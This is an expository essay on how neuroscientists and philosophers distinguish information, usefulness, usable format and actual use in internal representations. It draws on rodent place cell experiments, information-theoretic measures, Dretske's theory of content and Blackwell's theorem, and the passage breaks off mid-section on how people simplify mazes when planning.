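# Information, usefulness, usable format and use in internal representations

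## The four aspects and how they come apart

Neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers of mind use "representation" for a state inside a brain or a machine that stands for something else, usually something outside it. Standard examples are the pattern of firing in a rat's brain that corresponds to one corner of a maze and the activity in a self-driving car's software that corresponds to a stop sign. Researchers use such states to explain behaviour. They might say, for example, that a rat turns left because something in its brain stands for food on the left. They disagree about what makes a state a representation. Some require only that the state vary with the thing it stands for. Others also require that the variation matter to the animal, that other parts of the brain be able to detect it, or that there be proof that the state changes what the animal does.

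In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) treat these demands as four separate aspects of a state: information, usefulness, usable format and actual use. A state can have some of them and lack others.

In a rat searching a maze for food, an internal state is any condition inside the rat that a researcher can measure, most often the firing of many neurons at once, written as a list of numbers. An internal state may or may not turn out to be a representation. Some neurons in the hippocampus, a structure that animals need for navigation and memory, fire mainly when the animal is in one place, and neuroscientists call them place cells. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded these cells in rats heading for a goal in a maze. The firing depended on the rat's direction as well as its position, and the directions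 that produced the most firing converged near the goal. When the experimenters moved the goal, the point of convergence moved towards the new goal.

The content of a state is what the state is about. The content of the place cells' activity might be "I am in the north corner" or "the goal is that way", and choosing between such candidates is a separate problem. Content need not match anything real, since a person can think of a unicorn.

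A downstream process is any later stage that can receive input from the state. For place cells, one such stage is in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that helps an animal select actions by their expected value. Barnstedt, Mocellin and Remy (2024), in *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior*, studied mice that had learned where on a track to lick for a reward. When light silenced the hippocampal neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, the mice licked less just before they reached the spot.

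### The definitions

A state carries information about a feature of the world when the two are statistically dependent, so knowing the state helps to predict the feature. For example, a rat's place cells carry information about its location.

Information is useful when it bears on a goal or task. The position of the food is useful to a hungry rat. The fine texture of the maze walls usually is not, though it becomes useful if the rat starts looking for a place to climb out.

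Information is in a usable format when a specified reader can extract it and act on it. Researchers often choose a linear decoder as the reader, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They usually assume that a later stage of neurons could do roughly the same.

A state is in actual use when it causally affects later processing or behaviour. The effect on behaviour may be delayed. If the sight of a dead end alters the rat's memory today and its choice of corridor tomorrow, the rat's brain has used that state.

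In *Clarifying the Conceptual Dimensions of Representation in Neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) divide the topic differently, into sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They call a neural response functional when it makes information available to other cognitive processes, such as the preparation of a movement. Functionality therefore covers part of usable format and part of actual use.

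### Cases

The retina's output is the usual example of information that is useful but not in a usable format. It carries information about what the animal is looking at, which matters for many tasks, but a linear decoder cannot recover the object's identity from it. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) calls this "object tangling", which the later stages of the visual system have to undo.

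Wall texture can show the opposite combination. If a linear decoder can extract the texture from some later visual area of the rat's brain, the information is easy to read but doesn't help the rat solve the maze. In the retinal signals, the same texture might be both irrelevant and hard to read. Texture can be useful in other tasks. Barnstedt and colleagues ran mice on a 360-centimetre belt with six differently textured zones and a reward zone that had no other marking. Texture was a guide to position there, and many place cells fired across the whole of one texture zone.

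Information can also be useful and readable yet have little effect on behavior. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) trained rats to listen to clicks from two speakers and then poke their noses into the port on the side with more clicks. Neurons in the posterior parietal cortex fire increasingly during the clicks, and their firing rises faster when the evidence is stronger. The running tally is present, the task requires it, and it looks easy to read. Yet silencing the area on both sides with a drug reduced performance by only 3.6%, and the drop was not significant in any single rat. Half that dose in a frontal area with similar signals reduced performance by 10.3%.

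The drug evidently worked, because on trials without clicks, where either port gave a reward, silencing the parietal cortex on one side pushed the rats' choices strongly towards that side. During the click task, silencing one side of the parietal cortex biased choices by 15.1% when the frontal area was silenced on both sides. Erlich and colleagues take this as a sign that the parietal cortex has a weak influence, which the frontal signal normally overrides. *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* reports that silencing areas of the mouse cortex impaired the accumulation of evidence in a different task, and the parietal cortex was among the areas tested. So the rat result is best read as near-disuse in one task, since an experimenter would have to test every task to show that a state makes no difference to anything.

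Research on the parietal cortex also shows that the brain can use information that makes its performance worse. In *Posterior parietal cortex represents sensory history and mediates its effects on behaviour*, Akrami and colleagues (2018) gave rats a working-memory task in which each trial consisted of two sounds separated by a delay (Simons Foundation, *How Prior Experience Influences Working Memory*, 2018). Sounds from earlier trials were irrelevant to the right answer, but the parietal neurons carried far more information about the earlier trials than about the current one. When the researchers silenced the area, the rats did better because the earlier sounds influenced their choices less.

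"Not useful" here means not useful for this task. Bitzidou, Bale and Maravall (2018), in *Cortical Lifelogging*, treat the signal as one of the heuristics the brain uses to compare information, which can bias behaviour as a side effect. A record of recent sounds may well be useful to a rat in surroundings where one sound helps to predict the next.

All four aspects are present in an experiment on place cells. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, trained mice to run along a two-metre virtual track and to stop and lick in one zone for sugar water. They recorded about 600 neurons in each session and identified the place cells that fired in the reward zone. They then used light to activate those cells before the mouse reached the zone. Typically only a dozen or so of the targeted cells responded, but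 the mice began to lick early, as if they had arrived. Licking tended to increase more when more of the targeted cells responded.

These cells carry information about position, position matters for getting the reward, and some downstream process can evidently read the signal and act on it. The experiment shows that activity in the cells is enough to bias behaviour, but not whether the mice could find the zone without them. The light probably also activated some neurons outside the imaged plane.

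In the table, "usable format" means a form that a linear decoder, or one of similar power, can decode. The first and third rows are illustrations, and the rest are empirical cases.

| Case | Information | Useful for the task | Usable format | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall material, in the retinal signals of a rat solving a maze | yes | no | no | no |
| Object identity, in the signals leaving the retina | yes | yes | no | only after further processing |
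| Wall texture, in a later visual area of the same rat | yes | no | yes | no |
| Tally of clicks in rat parietal cortex (Erlich and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | very little |
| Sounds from earlier trials in rat parietal cortex (Akrami and colleagues) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Reward position in mouse place cells (Robinson and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Whether every combination is possible

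Four yes-or-no aspects give sixteen combinations, but some of them make no sense. By the definitions above, usefulness and usable format are properties of the information in a state, so a state that carries no information can have neither. Such a state can still differ in whether it affects anything. That leaves eight combinations for states that carry information and two for states that carry none, or ten in total.

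A state that carries no information can affect behaviour. Baker and colleagues use the example of a frog catching prey. A stroke, or random noise in the frog's brain, might disturb the catch without being about prey or anything else. If an experimenter instead stimulates exactly the neurons that normally respond to a worm, the frog hallucinates a worm and strikes at empty air. Both disturbances affect behaviour with no worm present, but only the hallucination does so through what the neural state is about.

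Robinson and colleagues ran a control relevant to this difference. In some sessions they activated a larger number of neurons that were not place cells, and licking did not increase. Activating place cells for the start of the track did not increase licking either, and the mice ran past the reward zone more often. The effect depended on where the activated cells normally fire, which is hard to explain as a general disturbance.

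Causal difference alone is therefore a weak test of use. A stricter test would require a downstream process to extract the information and act on it. Any state that passed would have to carry information in a format that process can read, so the ten combinations would shrink to seven. This argument holds only if the reader stays the same throughout. A linear decoder cannot read retinal signals, but animals still see using them because the rest of the visual system is a much more powerful reader.

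Imagined routes are harder to fit into the definitions. Place cells sometimes fire in an order that corresponds to a path the animal is not on, and some researchers interpret the sequence as an imagined journey, even through parts of a maze the animal has never visited. This firing does not track the animal's current position, but it could help the animal plan, or learn the maze faster later.

We can keep the definitions intact by saying that the firing carries information about something else, such as the layout the animal has already learned or the route it will eventually take. This works well for a familiar maze but less well for a corridor that the animal has never seen and never enters. Baker and colleagues accept that a useful state need not carry information about the present state of the world, and they see such cases as the beginning of a split between usefulness and information.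 At the least, a claim that a state carries no information is incomplete without the feature and time it refers to.

### Origin of the distinction

The distinction grew out of the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience meeting, which in 2020 introduced the "generative adversarial collaboration", a format that the Simons Foundation (2021) describes as a way to make scientific disagreements explicit and productive. Seven researchers from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science held a workshop in this format on 1 October 2021. In their proposal, *What makes representations "useful"?*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2021) asked what makes representations useful in content and in form, and how a representation's downstream effect contributes to its meaning. They planned to discuss mainly visual perception.

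*Use and Usability*, a poster that Lange, Baker and colleagues (2024) presented at the 2024 meeting, listed three aspects: useful content, usable format and downstream use. It mentioned information only as something that representations carry in any case. The full paper, which Baker and colleagues published in *Neurons, Behavior, Data Analysis, and Theory* on 17 April 2026, lists information as a separate aspect. The longer list can therefore describe a state that carries information but has none of the other three aspects, as with the information about the wall's material in the rat's retinal signals.

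The paper does not define representation. Baker and colleagues write that a single definition would undermine their aim of comparing how different fields and projects use the word, and they doubt that even they could all agree on one. Instead, they sort the uses into three levels. One neuroscientist might say that the rat's parietal cortex represents the tally of clicks, while another denies it because silencing the area has little effect. The two may accept all the same measurements, but the first is talking about information and format, and the second about actual use.

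## Carrying information

The statistical dependence between an internal state and a feature of the world can be strong or weak. Researchers usually measure its strength with information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 for engineers designing communication systems.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about something. Suppose a rat is equally likely to be in any of the four corners of a box. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to find it ("Is it in the north half?" and "Is it in the east half?"), so the entropy of its location is 2 bits. If the rat spent 97% of its time in one corner and 1% in each of the others, the entropy would be only about 0.24 bits, because a guess would nearly always be right. For a feature s whose possible values each have a probability p, the formula is

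H(s) = −Σ p log2 p

where the sum runs over all the values.

The conditional entropy H(s|r) is the uncertainty about s that remains, on average, once someone knows the internal state r. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

Suppose a group of neurons fires whenever the rat is in the north half of the box and never otherwise. When the neurons fire, the rat could be in either of two corners, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The firing therefore carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about location. It would carry 0 bits if the neurons fired equally often in every corner. Mutual information is symmetric, so the location carries as much information about the firing as the firing does about the location.

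Linear correlation can miss a dependence that mutual information captures. If a neuron in a rat's brain fires fast when the rat is at either end of a track and slowly when it is in the middle, the firing rate may have no linear correlation with the rat's position, even though it is a good predictor of the rat's distance from the middle.

Mutual information is hard to estimate because it depends on the probability of every combination of values, and an experiment on hundreds of neurons samples only a tiny fraction of them. Many researchers train a decoder instead. As Pohl and colleagues explain, a decoder's performance gives only a lower limit on the information the state carries. If the decoder beats chance on fresh data, the state carries information about the feature, but a decoder can also fail because it is too simple or there is too little data. For the same reason, a decoder that does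 better with shape than with colour does not prove that the state carries more information about shape.

### Information along a causal chain

Suppose a feature s affects a state r1, and r1 affects a later state r2. If r2 depends on s only through r1, then

I(s;r2) ≤ I(s;r1)

This is the data processing inequality. Each step can preserve or lose information about the source, but no step can add any. Once we know r1, r2 adds no information about s, so r1 and r2 together carry exactly as much information about s as r1 alone. Together they also carry at least as much as r2 alone, so r2 cannot carry more than r1.

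For example, suppose a rat is equally likely to be in the north or south half of a box, and r1 matches the true half 90% of the time. Then r1 carries about 0.53 bits. If r2 copies r1 correctly 90% of the time, r2 matches the true half only 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. No later stage that works from r2 alone can recover the lost information.

The inequality implies that the retina's output already contains any information about an object that later visual areas receive through the eyes. A later area can carry more information about the object than the retina does at that moment, but only if it has another source, such as sound or a memory of what the animal saw a minute ago.

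The later stages of vision must therefore do something other than add information about the object. Pohl and colleagues note that a sophisticated decoder can recover an object's category from early visual areas. In the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, activity varies mainly with the category and much less with details such as the object's orientation. Measuring the number of bits about the category would not reveal this difference.

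### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

A raw number of bits is also hard to interpret. One bit settles the result of a coin toss, but identifying one face among a thousand takes about 10 bits. Pohl and colleagues therefore turn mutual information into proportions, using r for the neural response, s for the feature of interest and n for any other features:

- Sensitivity is I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about s that r removes.
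- Specificity is I(s;r)/H(r), the share of the variation in r that s explains.
- Invariance is 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s). With s held fixed, r may still vary, and invariance is the share of this remaining variation that n does not explain.

Each measure ranges from 0 to 1. Sensitivity and specificity have different meanings in medicine, where a test's sensitivity is the proportion of ill people who test positive and its specificity is the proportion of healthy people who test negative.

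Pohl and colleagues illustrate the measures with a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Let s be whether an apple is ripe, with ripe and unripe equally likely, so H(s) is 1 bit. Let the response r have four equally likely values, A, B, C and D, so H(r) is 2 bits. A and B occur only with ripe apples, and C and D only with unripe ones.

Knowing r removes all uncertainty about s, whether the apple is ripe, so the mutual information is 1 bit and the sensitivity is 1/1 = 1. The specificity is 1/2 = 0.5, because ripeness explains only half of the variation in r. Something else determines whether a ripe apple produces A or B.

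Now suppose the apples are red or green, with each colour equally common among ripe and unripe ones. If red ripe apples always produce A and green ripe ones B, and colour separates C from D in the same way, then colour explains all of the spare bit. I(n;r|s) and H(r|s) are both 1 bit, so the invariance to colour is 0. If random noise determines whether the response is A or B, and C or D, then colour explains none of the spare bit and the invariance is 1. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so a specificity of 0.5 shows that something besides ripeness affects the response but doesn't identify it.

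Sensitivity can also be low while specificity is high. If apples came in four equally common grades of ripeness and the response separated only the top two grades from the bottom two, sensitivity would be 0.5 and specificity 1. Invariance would be undefined, because the response would be the same for all apples of a given grade and the formula would divide zero by zero.

### Leaving out a feature

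These results depend on which features the researcher includes. If the apples in an experiment usually turn red when they ripen, and the researcher leaves colour out of the analysis, a response that depends only on colour will appear to represent ripeness.

Suppose colour matches ripeness in 90% of the apples, with red and green equally common, and let r be a perfect copy of colour. Then r carries about 0.53 bits about ripeness, a sensitivity of 0.53, which many experimenters would consider good. But r is the same for every red apple and the same for every green one, so once colour is known, r carries no further information about ripeness. Pohl and colleagues measure this with conditional sensitivity, I(s;r|n)/H(s|n), where s is ripeness and n is colour. Here it is 0. The invariance to colour is also 0, because colour explains all of the variation in r that ripeness doesn't.

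If every ripe apple were red and every unripe one green, no analysis could separate the two explanations. The experimenter would need different apples, such as a variety that can be green when ripe. This is why researchers often choose unnatural stimuli, in which features that normally go together vary independently.

Unnatural stimuli also affect the results, because entropy depends on how often each value occurs. Pohl and colleagues cite work on hearing in which natural sounds gave higher estimates of specificity than unnatural ones. A sensitivity of 0.53 therefore depends on the set of apples used as well as on the response, and the same neurons could have a different sensitivity for apples in an orchard.

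### Number in the parietal cortex

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the parietal cortex represents number, meaning how many things are in a collection. Pohl and colleagues review the dispute. In a brain-scanning study of people comparing numbers, Pinel and colleagues (1999) found that parietal activity depended on how far apart the numbers were. Nieder and Miller (2004) found that the firing rates of parietal neurons in monkeys depended on the number of items. So few researchers doubt that the area is sensitive to number, and experiments that disrupt it suggest that the brain uses this information.

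The sceptics propose that the area responds to a general quantity that mixes number with size and other features. The main evidence against them is that the responses stay the same when the presentation changes. In Nieder and Miller's monkeys, the responses were invariant to low-level visual features. Pinel and colleagues found invariance between symbolic and non-symbolic presentations, and Nieder (2012) found it between things the monkeys saw and things they heard.

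Two other studies support the sceptics. Harvey and colleagues (2013) used brain scans to estimate which number each patch of parietal cortex responds to most strongly, and found that this number depended on the size of the items. Pinel and colleagues (2004) found that activity in overlapping parietal areas depended on both number and the size of the numerals.

A response to a mixture of number and size can look like a response to number alone. Suppose displays have few or many items, the items are small or large, and all four combinations are equally common. Let the response be 0 for few small items, 1 for few large or many small items, and 2 for many large items. Its sensitivity to number is 0.5 and its invariance to size is 0. But with size held fixed, it distinguishes few from many perfectly, so its conditional sensitivity to number is 1. An experiment that holds size fixed and varies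 only number would therefore give an excellent result for a response that isn't specific to number. Nieder, Freedman and Miller (2002) tested neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex in roughly this way, holding the density, shape and total area of dots fixed. This rules out the possibility that the neurons respond only to those other quantities, but they could still respond to a mixture of those quantities and number.

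The evidence for invariance is weaker in one respect than the evidence against it, because it depends on finding no effect of size, and a small sample or a crude measure could hide a real effect. But a scanner pools the activity of a great many neurons, so an effect of size in a scan does not show that number and size are inseparable in the neurons themselves. There is a useful precedent in the primary visual cortex, where individual neurons respond to the contrast of an edge as well as its orientation, but a decoder that uses the whole population can recover the orientation at any contrast.

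Pohl and colleagues suggest that the parietal findings may fit together in a similar way. Tudusciuc and Nieder (2007) provide evidence that one population of neurons carries number and related quantities together, and Castaldi and colleagues (2019) suggest that the neurons may become tuned specifically to number when the task requires it. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for treating low invariance as evidence against a representation. In the apple example, the response whose spare bit encoded colour had an invariance of 0, yet a reader that treated A and B alike, and C and D alike, could recover ripeness without error. The test in such a case is whether some later process can ignore the other information.

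### Dretske's account of content

Mutual information is an average over all the states that could occur. It measures an amount of information but doesn't specify what any one state is about. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to fill this gap in his 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) gives the example of two messages, one that a grandmother has had a stroke and one that a daughter is getting married. We can average the amount of information in the two messages, but they have no average content.

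Dretske defines content for individual signals. A signal carries the information that something is the case if the probability that it is the case is exactly 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A fuel gauge's reading carries the information that there is petrol left only if the tank cannot be empty when the gauge gives that reading. The receiver's knowledge matters because it can narrow the possibilities in advance. If a chess player already knows that a knight is on one of two squares, a message that it is not on the first carries the information that it is on the second.

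The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the temperature next door, even if both rooms happen to be at 22 degrees, because its reading would not change if only the other room cooled down. This definition also rules out false information, so misrepresentation needs a separate explanation.

Dretske defends the strict requirement of a probability of exactly 1 by showing what goes wrong with anything lower. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A signal could then carry the information that a ball is red (probability 0.91) and the information that it is heavy (0.91) but not the information that it is red and heavy, since the probability of both could be below 0.9. Copying would fail too. In the rat example, r2 matches r1 with a probability of 0.9 and r1 matches the true half of the box with a probability of 0.9, but r2 matches the true half with a probability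 of only 0.82. So r2 would not carry the information about the box, even though each step met the threshold. Dretske holds that a copy of a copy must carry whatever the original carried, which he calls the xerox principle. He also argues that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. For example, if someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we don't know that it is red, although the probability is 0.94.

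In *Probability and information*, a commentary in the same journal issue, Suppes replies that the requirement excludes nearly all real measurement. Geiger counters miss some particles and sometimes click when there are none, but he thinks it would be absurd to conclude that an experiment that uses one conveys no information. He also accepts the two consequences that Dretske wants to avoid, namely that we should be less sure of two claims together than of either alone, and that copies of copies get worse.

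For brains, Suppes's position is more convincing than Dretske's. Neurons are noisy, and if the probability must be 1, a place cell that occasionally fires in the wrong corner does not carry the information that the rat is in the correct one. Dretske could answer that only relevant alternatives count, so remote possibilities of error do not lower the probability, but place cells routinely misfire. The data processing inequality also allows for information to be lost along a noisy chain. Dretske's definition does have the advantage of yielding a content that someone can put into a sentence. With probabilities below 1, we can state how much information r carries about location, but we need a further rule to get from that amount to the content "the rat is in the north corner".

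### What information leaves open

Carrying information is too common to be enough for representation. Baker and colleagues point out that a person's heart rate carries information about how excited or anxious the person is, and that green leaves carry information about past sunlight. If carrying information were enough, leaves would represent sunlight, and because mutual information is symmetric, causes would represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes. Requiring more information does not help, since tree rings record a tree's age more accurately than most neurons record anything.

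Some researchers accept a broad definition of representation. In machine learning, people often count any state that varies with the input as a representation of the input, and then study which representations are better. This is consistent and avoids arguments about what the word means, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know what brains do that leaves don't.

The information a signal carries also does not determine a single content. In Baker and colleagues' example, a neuron in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a piece of visual texture. The same is true under Dretske's stricter definition, where a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle. He regards this as correct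 for information, although the meaning of a sentence is narrower.

The measures of Pohl and colleagues can rule out some of the candidates. A stripe painted on a wall makes an edge in the image where there is no boundary between objects. If the neuron fires just as much for the stripe as for a real boundary, it may carry no information about boundaries once the image edge is held fixed. But this test is too strict, because visual neurons receive information about an object only through the image on the retina. Once that image is held fixed, they carry no further information about the object. By this test alone, visual neurons would represent only patterns of light and not objects.

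Invariance can support the opposite conclusion. A neuron in the inferotemporal cortex may respond the same way to many different images of one object, which is a reason to say that it represents the object. So we have to decide which test should count for more, and we can't decide that from the amount of information.

Representations of absent or imaginary things are also hard to explain in terms of carrying information. When someone pictures a unicorn, their state is about a unicorn, but it can't vary with unicorns because there are none. An experimenter could ask people to picture a unicorn on some trials and a horse on others, and then decode which instruction they had followed. This would show that the state carries information about the instruction, but the person is picturing a unicorn, not the instruction. Goals raise the same problem, since a thirsty animal can seek water where there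 is none. Pohl and colleagues restrict their framework to representations that carry information about the past, present or future state of the world, and acknowledge that imaginings and goals fall outside it.

### Evidence that does not start from covariation

Some philosophers object to starting with covariation, the way a neural response varies with a feature. Aizawa, in *The Evidence for Representations*, argues that researchers can also infer representations from behaviour because the representations would explain it, a kind of inference called abduction. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats have cognitive maps, based on how they found their way through mazes. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky did not report place cells until 1971. If Tolman had good reasons in 1948, evidence for a representation need not include neural recordings.

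The behaviourist B. F. Skinner distrusted such inferences because a psychologist can always invent inner ideas with whatever properties the behaviour seems to require. Aizawa responds that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley reasoned by abduction in their Nobel Prize-winning work on nerve cells, so a general ban on abduction would exclude some of the best science. This rules out a general ban, but it doesn't show that any particular inference from behaviour to a representation is sound. Aizawa grants that abduction may have limits and that nobody has yet worked out what they are.

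According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan instead think that the debate went wrong by assuming that single neurons encode information in their firing. In their view, to claim that a brain represents something is to claim that a "latent structure" governs the behaviour of the whole organism. Such a structure could take many physical forms, and in some of them the responses of single neurons would hardly matter. Burnston had already questioned the related assumption that distinct parts of the brain each carry a distinct content, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*.

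Defenders of the information measures can accept much of this. The definition of mutual information doesn't require r to be the firing of one neuron. Pohl and colleagues usually take it to be the activity of a population, and in principle it could be the strengths of the connections between neurons, which depend on what the animal has learned. Such a structure would be much harder to measure than the firing of a neuron, but if it is for finding food in a particular maze, it should differ between rats that have learned different mazes, and so covary with the maze across animals instead of from moment to moment.

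Behavioural evidence also involves covariation. Tolman inferred maps from the way rats' choices varied with the layout of the maze. Pohl and colleagues treat behavioural research as a normal first step: psychologists identify the feature that the animal represents, and neuroscientists then look for the neural response. Behaviour alone can reveal sensitivity to a feature, as well as failures of invariance when one feature interferes with judgements of another. It cannot give a value for specificity, which requires measuring how much the neural response varies.

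Tolman's evidence supported the claim that rats have some kind of map, but it gave no reason to look in the hippocampus. To connect the map with particular cells, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky had to find that the cells' firing varied with the rat's position. Aizawa asks whether this step is itself an abduction from the correlation to a representation that would explain it. If it is, covariation and abduction are not rivals, because the correlation is one of the things the hypothesis has to explain.

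*Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* takes a more sceptical view. It accepts representations at higher levels of analysis but denies that anyone has presented compelling evidence for them in neurons, and it criticises a 2024 version of Pohl and colleagues' framework on this point. A sceptic of this kind could accept that Tolman was right about the rat and still question whether a place cell's firing is anything more than a reliable response to a location.

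## How goals decide which information is useful

A hungry rat's brain might contain one state that identifies the exact texture of the maze walls and another that indicates only roughly where the food is. The first can carry ten times as many bits as the second without helping the rat find food. To work out how much a state helps, we also need to know what the animal is trying to do, which information theory leaves out. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, represents the animal's goals as payoffs.

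### The value of a state

Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, define a decision problem by the probabilities of the possible situations, the available actions, and the payoff of each action in each situation. The value of an internal state r is then the expected payoff of acting as well as possible given r, minus the expected payoff of acting as well as possible without it:

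V(r) = E[ max_a E(u(a,s) | r) ] − max_a E(u(a,s))

Here s is the situation, u(a,s) is the payoff of action a in that situation, and E is an average weighted by probability. The animal picks the best action for each value of r in the first term, but has to pick one action for all occasions in the second.

Suppose a rat must choose between two arms of a maze, one of which contains food. Each arm is equally likely to have it. The payoff is 1 for finding the food and 0 for missing it. State A identifies which of eight equally likely textures the walls have, so it carries 3 bits about texture, which is unrelated to the food's location. State B matches the food's side 80% of the time, so it carries about 0.28 bits about the side.

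Without either state, the rat finds the food 50% of the time. State B raises that to 80%, so B is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. State A leaves it at 50%, so A is worth 0.

Now suppose the rat wants to get out, either by climbing the wall or by running to another exit. Four of the eight textures are climbable, and the other exit is open exactly when the wall is not climbable. A guess succeeds half the time, but a rat with state A always chooses correctly, so A is worth 0.5. B is worth 0 because a rat with state B does no better than guessing.

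| State | Information | Value for choosing the arm with food | Value for choosing the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits about texture | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.28 bits about the food's side | 0.3 | 0 |

Even information about the relevant feature can be worthless. Suppose the food is in the left arm 90% of the time, and B still matches the true side 80% of the time. When B indicates the right arm, the probability that the food is on the left is still 0.69, so the rat should go left whatever B indicates. B carries roughly 0.1 bits of information about the food's side, but its value is 0 because it never changes the best choice.

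No state can have a negative value by this definition, because an ideal decision-maker can always ignore the state. Real animals are not ideal decision-makers, and in the experiment by Akrami and colleagues, the rats did worse because sounds from earlier trials influenced their choices. To describe such a case, we have to compare how well the animal actually does when it has the state and when it doesn't.

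### When one state is better for every task

Sometimes one state is at least as good as another whatever the task. The statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly when this happens in the early 1950s. His result depends on the idea of garbling. A state r2 is a garbling of r1 if someone could produce r2 from r1 alone, by adding noise or merging values, without taking another look at the world. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give Blackwell's theorem as the equivalence of two conditions:

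- In every decision problem, the best use of r1 has an expected payoff at least as high as the best use of r2.
- r2 is a garbling of r1.

The second condition implies the first because a rat with r1 could garble it and then do whatever it would have done with r2. The converse is much harder to prove. It means that if r2 is not a garbling of r1, r2 is better for at least one task.

For example, a state C that distinguishes only climbable textures from the others is a garbling of A, so it can't be better than A for any task. It is just as good for choosing the way out, but worse for recognising a particular maze by its walls. A and B, however, are each better than the other for one task. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out that the theorem implies neither of two such signals can be a garbling of the other.

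If r2 is a garbling of r1, the data processing inequality guarantees that r1 carries at least as many bits as r2. The reverse does not hold, and an example from Rauh and colleagues shows how badly it can fail. In terms of the rat, suppose a maze is empty with probability 3/8, has food on the left with probability 3/8 and has food on the right with probability 1/4. The rat can have one of two states, each with two possible values:

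- **State X1.** Half the time it has a value that leaves "empty" and "left" equally likely. Otherwise it has a value that makes "right" 50% likely and "empty" and "left" 25% each.
- **State X2.** Half the time it has a value that makes "empty" 75% likely and "left" 25%. Otherwise it has a value that leaves "left" and "right" equally likely.

X2 carries more information about the situation than X1 (about 0.66 bits versus 0.31), but X1 is more useful to the rat. A rat with X1 can go left on the first value and right on the second, and it will find food half the time. A rat with X2 can do no better than always go left, which it could do without any information, and it will find food 3/8 of the time. X1 therefore adds 1/8 to the rat's chance of finding food, and X2 adds nothing. Most of X2's information is about whether the maze is empty, and in an empty maze it makes no difference where the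 rat goes. Rauh and colleagues prove that X2 would carry at least as many bits as X1 however likely each of the three situations was.

Blackwell's theorem assumes a decision-maker who can make perfect use of any state. Bertschinger and Rauh note that the agent must know, or estimate, how the state depends on the situation. A later visual state that is a garbling of the retina's output can't be more valuable than that output to an ideal user, but it can be far more valuable to a real brain.

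### The best state for one task

A state can be useful and still contain a lot that the task doesn't need. For choosing the way out, two of A's three bits are superfluous. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed a way to find the best compromise between keeping relevant information and discarding the rest. Let x be the full input, y the feature that matters for the task and r the compressed state. The best r minimises

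I(r;x) − β I(r;y)

The first term is how much information r retains about the input, and the second is how much it retains about the relevant feature. β sets the weight given to each relevant bit. When β is 0, the best state retains no information, and it becomes more detailed as β grows.

For Baker and colleagues, the ideal state is sufficient, meaning it contains as much information about y as the input does, and minimal, meaning it contains nothing else. For the way out, x is the texture and y is whether the wall is climbable. A and C are both sufficient, since each shows whether the wall is climbable, but only C is minimal. The formula gives 3 − β for A, 1 − β for C and 0 for a state that carries no information. C is therefore always better than A, and it is better than no information when β is greater than 1.

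Real inputs can rarely be separated cleanly into relevant and irrelevant information. When inputs are noisy, discarding detail usually loses a little of the relevant information too. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, explains that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient summary, which is why Tishby and colleagues turned to a trade-off between discarding detail and keeping relevant information.

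In the bottleneck method, the researcher has to choose y, the feature of interest. Tishby and colleagues give the example of recorded speech, where y might be the words or the identity of the speaker. A transcript preserves the words in far fewer bits than the sound wave but loses the voice. Tishby and colleagues were trying to improve on rate-distortion theory, an older approach in which the researcher must specify in advance how bad each kind of error is, which is harder than choosing y.

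The bottleneck formula also leaves out the payoffs. When the food was on the left 90% of the time, B was useless for choosing an arm, but it carried 0.1 bits about the food's side, which the formula would count as relevant. The formula works better when an animal needs to know about a feature for many purposes than when it faces one particular choice.

Even a single goal can involve more than one relevant feature. In machine learning, an agent pursuing a goal may need both to estimate how promising its situation is and to choose its next movement. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) tested whether a compressed description of the goal optimised for the estimate is also best for choosing the movement. The experimenters gave ideal intermediate goals to the part of the agent that controls movement, so poor planning could not explain any failure. The estimates were reliable, rising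 along the best route as they should, but the description was still not the best one for predicting actions.

### How people simplify a scene

People seem to discard irrelevant detail when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked participants to move a dot from a start to a goal on a map of a maze with a black cross in the centre and several blue obstacles. Participants could see the whole maze, so the experiment tested only which obstacles they would take into account.

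Ho and colleagues assume that a person plans with some subset c of the obstacles, and they define the value of representation as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

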